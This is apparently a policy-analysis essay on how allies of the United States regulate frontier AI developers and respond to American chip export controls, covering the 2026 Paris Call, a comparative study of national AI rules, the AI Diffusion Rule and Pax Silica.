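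BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Yet the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the conference, and OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier. The two texts ask for similar things from companies, including independent testing, so a company can comply with both. The Paris Call adds commitments by governments and a plan to publish results, which Washington has avoided, but calling it a rival to the American approach would overstate the difference.

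Britain and Japan also took part without signing. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more technical exchange but said countries could monitor models in different ways. Global News names Japan among the initial supporters, but Japan is not on the official list.

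Synthesia of Britain, Sakana AI of Japan and Black Forest Labs of Germany signed although their countries did not. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a German news agency report, also notes that no EU representative was on the list of participants and raises the possibility that Macron was bypassing Brussels. France may prefer a voluntary framework it leads over an EU law it once tried to soften.

### Do states with their own developers write their own rules?

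The American approach is voluntary, so any binding duty on frontier developers departs from it. If having capable models of their own made allies more independent, France, Canada and South Korea should be more willing than other allies to impose such duties.

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of nineteen countries and the EU. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks from general-purpose models, evaluating the models, banning certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. They checked each rule against its original text and asked outside experts to review the results. They also recorded when a thorough search found nothing, so a blank is some evidence that no such rule exists.

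Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties for model providers to assess or manage large-scale risks.

| Jurisdiction | Own developers | Binding duties on model developers | 2025 Paris statement | 2026 Paris Call |
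|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Through EU law | Signed | Signed |
| Canada | Cohere | None | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | Through national law | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Japan | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks | None | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, American-owned | None | Refused | Not a signatory |
| Netherlands | None of note | Through EU law | Signed | Signed |

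Capability explains little of this pattern. France has binding rules because the EU adopted them. Schwab and colleagues list French and German rules separately from EU law to show which rules each country wrote itself and which it inherited, and neither country has defined general-purpose AI in its own binding law. Canada's only definition covers generative AI and comes from non-binding guidance. The Canadian government is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, and Prime Minister Mark Carney has signed both the Finnish and French declarations, so Canada has so far shown its independence through investment and declarations.

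South Korea looks like the exception. Its AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. But the National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, six months before the national model contest began, so the contest cannot have caused it. The act's implementing decree applies these safety duties only to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Schwab and colleagues, relying on other researchers' published estimates of training compute, conclude that no South Korean developer had trained a model on that scale by July. For now, the duties probably fall only on foreign developers.

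This makes the law look independent of Washington, but its penalties are mild and would hardly affect an American developer. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Japan's softer law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, lets the government investigate harm and advise companies, and asks companies to cooperate, but sets no fines. Schwab and colleagues found Japanese guidance on all four subjects and no binding rule on any. Japan is also investing in model capability. According to Brookings, its new Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips to develop models for robots and industry. Nothing suggests so far that this investment has made the government want stricter rules.

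Having its own AI developer may even push a government towards lighter rules, as Mistral's influence on France in 2023 suggests. Some of the strictest proposals in the study come from countries with no comparable developer to protect. Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil would make AI providers assess large-scale risks, though none had become law by the end of July. If capable states do write "more independent" rules, those rules may therefore be lighter, since a government can use its independence to regulate less.

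Regulatory tradition better explains the form of the rules. The EU often makes manufacturers show that a product is safe before they sell it, and it based much of the AI Act on that approach. Japanese ministries often rely on guidance that companies follow without the threat of fines. Schwab and colleagues found that four-fifths of the bodies responsible for these rules had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that duties usually fell on companies those bodies already regulated. In Australia, for example, a binding online safety standard applies to suppliers of internet services and not to the companies that train models.

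However, almost any choice can be made to fit a country's traditions afterwards. Tradition also does not explain why South Korea moved closer to the EU's approach than Japan did. The study may exaggerate the EU's lead, since Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they based their framework partly on the AI Act. They left out companies' voluntary commitments and anything to do with national security, so much of the work Britain's institute does with the United States is not counted.

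Market size explains less about who writes binding rules. Japan's economy is more than twice the size of South Korea's, and India's is larger too, yet of the three only South Korea has binding duties for model developers. Size matters more once a rule exists. A developer can ignore a small market, but few American companies would give up the EU, which is one reason the EU could keep its duties under American pressure.

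It is less clear how far EU rules will change models sold elsewhere. European privacy law changed company practice worldwide because running one data system was cheaper than running several. Christoph (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so companies that sign will probably apply them everywhere. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, would bring some European requirements into models sold in the United States, while Meta, which did not, could try to meet its European duties another way.

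## How Washington tries to keep allies aligned: the AI Diffusion Rule and Pax Silica

Washington wants its allies to pay for data centres, keep advanced chips away from China and police their own exporters. But an ally that can do all this well can also refuse more easily. Blankenship (2024), in *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing*, calls the same problem in defence a "Goldilocks dilemma". Weak allies leave the United States to pay for deterring their enemies, while allies that can defend themselves have less reason to host American bases, join American sanctions or support the dollar.

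### Strong enough to help but not to leave

France is Blankenship's main example of an ally that was too strong. In the 1960s it had nuclear weapons, one of Europe's best armies and no border with the Soviet bloc. It spent heavily on its African possessions against American advice, left NATO's military command and exchanged large dollar reserves for gold.

*Promises under Pressure* (Blankenship, 2018) compares how four allies responded in the 1960s and 1970s when Washington wanted them to do more for their own defence.

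| Ally | Land border with a communist state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Yes | Made a much larger defence effort |
| South Korea | Yes | Built up its conventional forces |
| Britain | No | Did little more, and Washington needed its bases |
| Japan | No | Spent more, but still under 1% of GDP |

Exposure to attack fits the results better than wealth does, since West Germany and Britain were both large, rich allies and only one gave way. Blankenship argues that a threat to leave works on an ally that would be in danger without American troops, and that Washington has to reassure an ally that could manage alone.

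American officials handled Japan gently because they feared that a Japan forced to defend itself might become neutral and build nuclear weapons. President Nixon therefore sought only moderate increases in Japanese forces, and in 1972 Henry Kissinger told Japan's foreign minister that Washington was not pushing Japan to rearm.

Blankenship also counted the visits and public statements with which American leaders reassured their allies between 1950 and 2010. Blankenship estimates that an ally with twice the economy of another received about 25 percent more, and that an ally with the technical means to build a nuclear bomb received about 50 percent more than one without. The number of other alliances an ally had made no clear difference in most versions of the analysis. If that pattern carried over to AI, Washington would make more concessions to an ally that could build its own chips than to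 one that only had other alliances. But large allies also matter more to the United States, so fear of losing them may not explain all of the extra attention.

American officials have often wanted stronger allies but objected to specific plans for strengthening them. They have urged Europe to rely more on itself since the 1950s, but in 2000 the defence secretary, William Cohen, warned that a separate EU group inside NATO could make the alliance "a relic of the past". In 2019 the Trump administration complained that joint EU defence projects limited the role of non-EU firms, and threatened to restrict European arms makers' access to the American market.

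A patron can reduce the risk by tying an ally's forces to its own, so that they are effective alongside the patron's forces but not alone. West Germany's army had no independent command, though some American officials still worried about it. The equivalent in AI is to let allies build a great deal, as long as they use American chips and accept American terms.

### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration tried to set such terms for the whole world in a single regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule aimed to limit the spread of the most advanced models and the largest computing clusters while giving industry a three-year plan.

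| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 allies and partners | No limit |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Israel, Singapore and the UAE | A fixed amount per country through 2027, and more for approved companies |
| Barred | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes | Licence applications refused |

The favoured countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Poland and the Baltic states were left out, though they were among the strongest supporters of American security policy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests that officials had an unstated test, which was whether a country's export controls and enforcement resembled those of the US.

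South Korea does not fit that explanation well. Weeks earlier, BIS had denied it the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received for chipmaking equipment, because South Korea lacked equivalent controls. Its importance as a chipmaker may have mattered more. Officials may also have judged the risk of smuggling separately from Seoul's willingness to restrict its own exports.

### How the caps worked

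Each middle-group country could import computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips in total through 2027, worth roughly $1.25 billion. For comparison, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older, weaker chips. Because the cap counted computing power, it allowed fewer chips of each new, more powerful generation. By CSIS's conversion, it equaled about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s.

Buyers could get chips beyond the cap in two ways. Each could import up to 1,699 H100 equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. A company based in a middle-group country could also apply for its own allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. It first had to meet strict security rules, show that it was cutting Chinese suppliers out of its supply chain and pass a review by four American departments.

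American cloud companies could build in these countries too, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. An ally in that group therefore could not solve the problem simply by inviting Microsoft or Oracle to build there.

Under the rule, companies would also need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries, including models that foreigners trained on American chips. Published weights were exempt. CSIS pointed out that this exemption gave developers in the middle group a reason to release their models openly, when China was already the most active contributor of open models.

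### Why the middle group objected

The rule's stated aim was to keep the middle group at least one generation behind the leading models. The UAE, India and Singapore all objected to this, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Yet the rule would have made some purchases easier for the UAE. Middle Eastern countries already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have given them a quota and a clear path to a larger one. The UAE therefore seems to have objected to being ranked in the middle group as well as to the limits on its access.

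Malaysia had more to lose in practice. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of the 2027 total designed for advanced Nvidia chips. Much of the demand came from Chinese companies. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027.

CSIS argued that many governments had accepted American chip controls because the controls were aimed at China, and would reconsider once Washington applied them to their own industries. It thought a group of them might build a modest set of AI technologies of their own, good enough for most purposes, and slowly move out of American control, though it didn't expect these governments to side with China.

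Nobody can check this forecast against the rule's effects, because the rule's main requirements never applied. Shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. One reason BIS gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

Allied protests probably contributed, since Commerce repeated the allies' complaint almost word for word. But Washington had other reasons to agree with them. American companies wanted the same result, and Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, had published a series of attacks on the rule. The new administration was also undoing many of its predecessor's policies.

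Washington soon approved more chips for the UAE than the caps would have allowed. In November 2025 it approved 35,000 GB300s for G42, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the country's basic allowance and a third more than a single approved company could have had by the end of 2025. The May 2025 plan for 500,000 chips a year went much further.

### Selling complete American systems

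The Trump administration replaced quotas with export promotion, at least at first. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting "full-stack" packages of American chips, data centre systems, models and applications, on the reasoning that countries using American technology would be less likely to turn to Chinese suppliers.

The plan also took a harder line on allies' own exports, calling on them to adopt American controls and not to sell China what American firms no longer could. Against allies that made such sales anyway, it proposed using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its trade with a third one.

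The Commerce Department runs the resulting American AI Export Program. Some companies advised the department to let trusted foreign suppliers join the groups of firms offering the packages, but foreign firms appear to be ineligible, according to the Atlantic Council. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, announced a separate initiative to bring partner countries' companies into American AI systems. Commerce did not mention it in its guidance the following month.

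This makes the programme a poor deal for an ally with an AI industry, because its government can buy American products but its own companies cannot help supply them. The administration objected in 2019 when the EU similarly kept American firms out of its defence projects.

Washington also weakened its case for joint controls by relaxing its own. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made it easier for exporters to get licences to sell China some advanced chips. European politicians call the policy hypocritical.

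### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, which cover minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and data centres. The first seven countries to sign its declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE followed within months. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement about spreading the use of AI.

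The organisers seem to have looked for members that could each contribute something. Japan and South Korea make chips and the equipment for them, Australia has minerals, Britain and Israel design chips, Sweden makes mobile network equipment, and the Gulf states have energy and money. At least three members have promised investment from their sovereign wealth funds.

In return, members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* suggests that the scheme also implicitly promises members priority over ordinary customers if chips run short. It predicts that Washington will use the group to stop any outsider from gaining a new chokepoint like ASML's.

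Elcano nonetheless calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that creates no new policies, so governments can sign it without changing their laws, enforcing new rules or giving up sales. The declaration is also less focused on China than Washington's earlier schemes were, because the administration's officials disagree about whether China is mainly a customer, a competitor or an enemy.

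Joining Pax Silica requires little of members, which helps to explain the group's growth. Early on, Elcano thought India's absence showed that the group was only for countries at the technological frontier, but India soon joined. Elcano also expected Washington to keep the EU at a distance and deal with its members one by one, but the EU signed as a bloc on 25 June 2026. The European Commission had just published a package of laws to promote the EU's technological sovereignty, and it said that joining would support that goal.

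The Netherlands is the only signatory known to have held out against American persuasion. It attended the launch but turned down repeated requests to sign before agreeing in June. The MATCH Act's progress since then suggests that signing did not win the Dutch goodwill in Congress.

### The November 2026 rule

The government took 18 months to formally remove the Diffusion Rule. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not tell which parts were still valid. BIS withdrew most of it on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to chips.

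The new rule only partly resembles the Biden rule, though Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) treats it as a successor. Washington again uses chip exports to decide who may use computing power abroad, but it has dropped the quotas and the ranking of every country. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips before BIS added Singapore, Malaysia and three others. Most countries in the old middle group, including Poland, can now buy more freely than the Biden rule would have allowed.

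The limit on serving Chinese customers is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (BIS's measure of chip power), or about 760 H100s, for each data centre or set of linked data centres. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt, which may protect part of what ByteDance does in Malaysia.

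BIS also claimed that an older control had always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company or used mainly by one through remote access. It advised companies that had read the control more narrowly to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight.

Joining Pax Silica did not protect countries from any of this. Singapore, a founding member, now needs licences. Israel, another founder, is outside the group of countries whose chip designers can qualify as "authorized", so Israeli firms without individual approval immediately faced delays getting their chips made.

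Singapore had already been helping. In February 2025, its police began investigating the cloud company Megaspeed, which Washington accuses of sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore. Digital minister Josephine Teo said Singapore learned only around June 2025 that BIS was also interested in the company. Singapore then asked the American authorities for help with its inquiries and got little information from the American server maker Supermicro, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

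Singapore chose to negotiate over the new licences, and within two days of the announcement it had agreed with the US to work on arrangements for continued access (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said he wanted Singapore to help set the standard for trusted data centres (Chen, *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*). Chen advises Singapore to propose joint reforms before Washington asks, although Singapore has no duty to enforce American export controls.

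### Did any of it change what allies did?

Washington can respond to an ally in four ways: give way, reward cooperation, attach conditions to something the ally wants, or use US law to override the ally.

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Dropping the Diffusion Rule, 2025 | The UAE, India and Singapore joined Pax Silica |
| Reward | Exempting Japan from some equipment licences, 2024 | Japan kept adding to its control list |
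| Conditions | Offering G42 chips if it gave up Chinese hardware | G42 phased the hardware out |
| Compulsion | Restricting two older ASML machines, 2023 | The Netherlands adopted the same restriction in 2024 |

The evidence is strongest for attaching conditions to chip access. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, as the US had asked, and received the chips afterwards, but only that one company changed.

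Compulsion also produced a change in Dutch rules, though it mattered more for who issued the licences than for what ASML could sell.

Rewards have a worse record. Japan adopted its controls before it received its exemption, so the exemption cannot have caused them, although Tokyo may have expected something in return. Washington has offered South Korea the same exemption if it adopts equipment controls, but Seoul has not done so. The offer seems to have suited Japan, which had already decided to cooperate, without persuading South Korea.

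There is little evidence that accommodation changed any country's conduct. The three countries that later joined Pax Silica gave up nothing by signing, and none is known to have tightened its controls in exchange for the end of the caps. Washington may have avoided a quarrel, but the record would not show that.

### Whether pressure drives allies away

Blankenship found that allies reconsider their dependence when they doubt American protection. Japan had such doubts by its 1969 election, when many candidates of the pro-American ruling party called the alliance "a temporary evil". In the early 1970s Nixon withdrew troops from Asia and opened relations with China without consulting Japan. Left-wing parties that opposed the alliance gained seats, and Japan established its own relations with Beijing in September 1972. Yet Japan kept the alliance, built no nuclear weapons and spent somewhat more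 on defence, as Washington wanted.

Pressure may therefore produce both more cooperation and more hedging. A threat works best when the ally believes that complying will end it, as with West Germany's nuclear ambitions. An ally that doubts this may withhold cooperation to bargain with later. That could explain South Korea's delay over equipment controls, though its trade with China is a sufficient reason by itself.

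Washington's promises on AI have been unreliable. The US government ranked the world's countries in January 2025, abandoned the ranking in May, and imposed new licence requirements on a founding member of Pax Silica in November 2026. The South Korean chipmakers lost their long-term permission to equip factories in China even as they planned large investments in America. Allies therefore have little reason to think that matching American controls would protect them from new restrictions.

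Allies are also less able to break with Washington on AI than Japan was when it opened relations with China. In early 2025 CSIS estimated that Huawei was one or two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing, and Chinese chipmakers still cannot meet demand at home. This favours Washington in the short run, since an ally angry with it may have to keep buying American chips for years.

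It also means the lack of departures so far is weak evidence of whether the pressure is doing harm. CSIS expected a slow drift out of American control rather than an open break. A government that decided in 2025 to design its own AI chips would probably have none to install by the end of 2026, and until it did, its imports would look like those of a country that planned to keep buying from the US.
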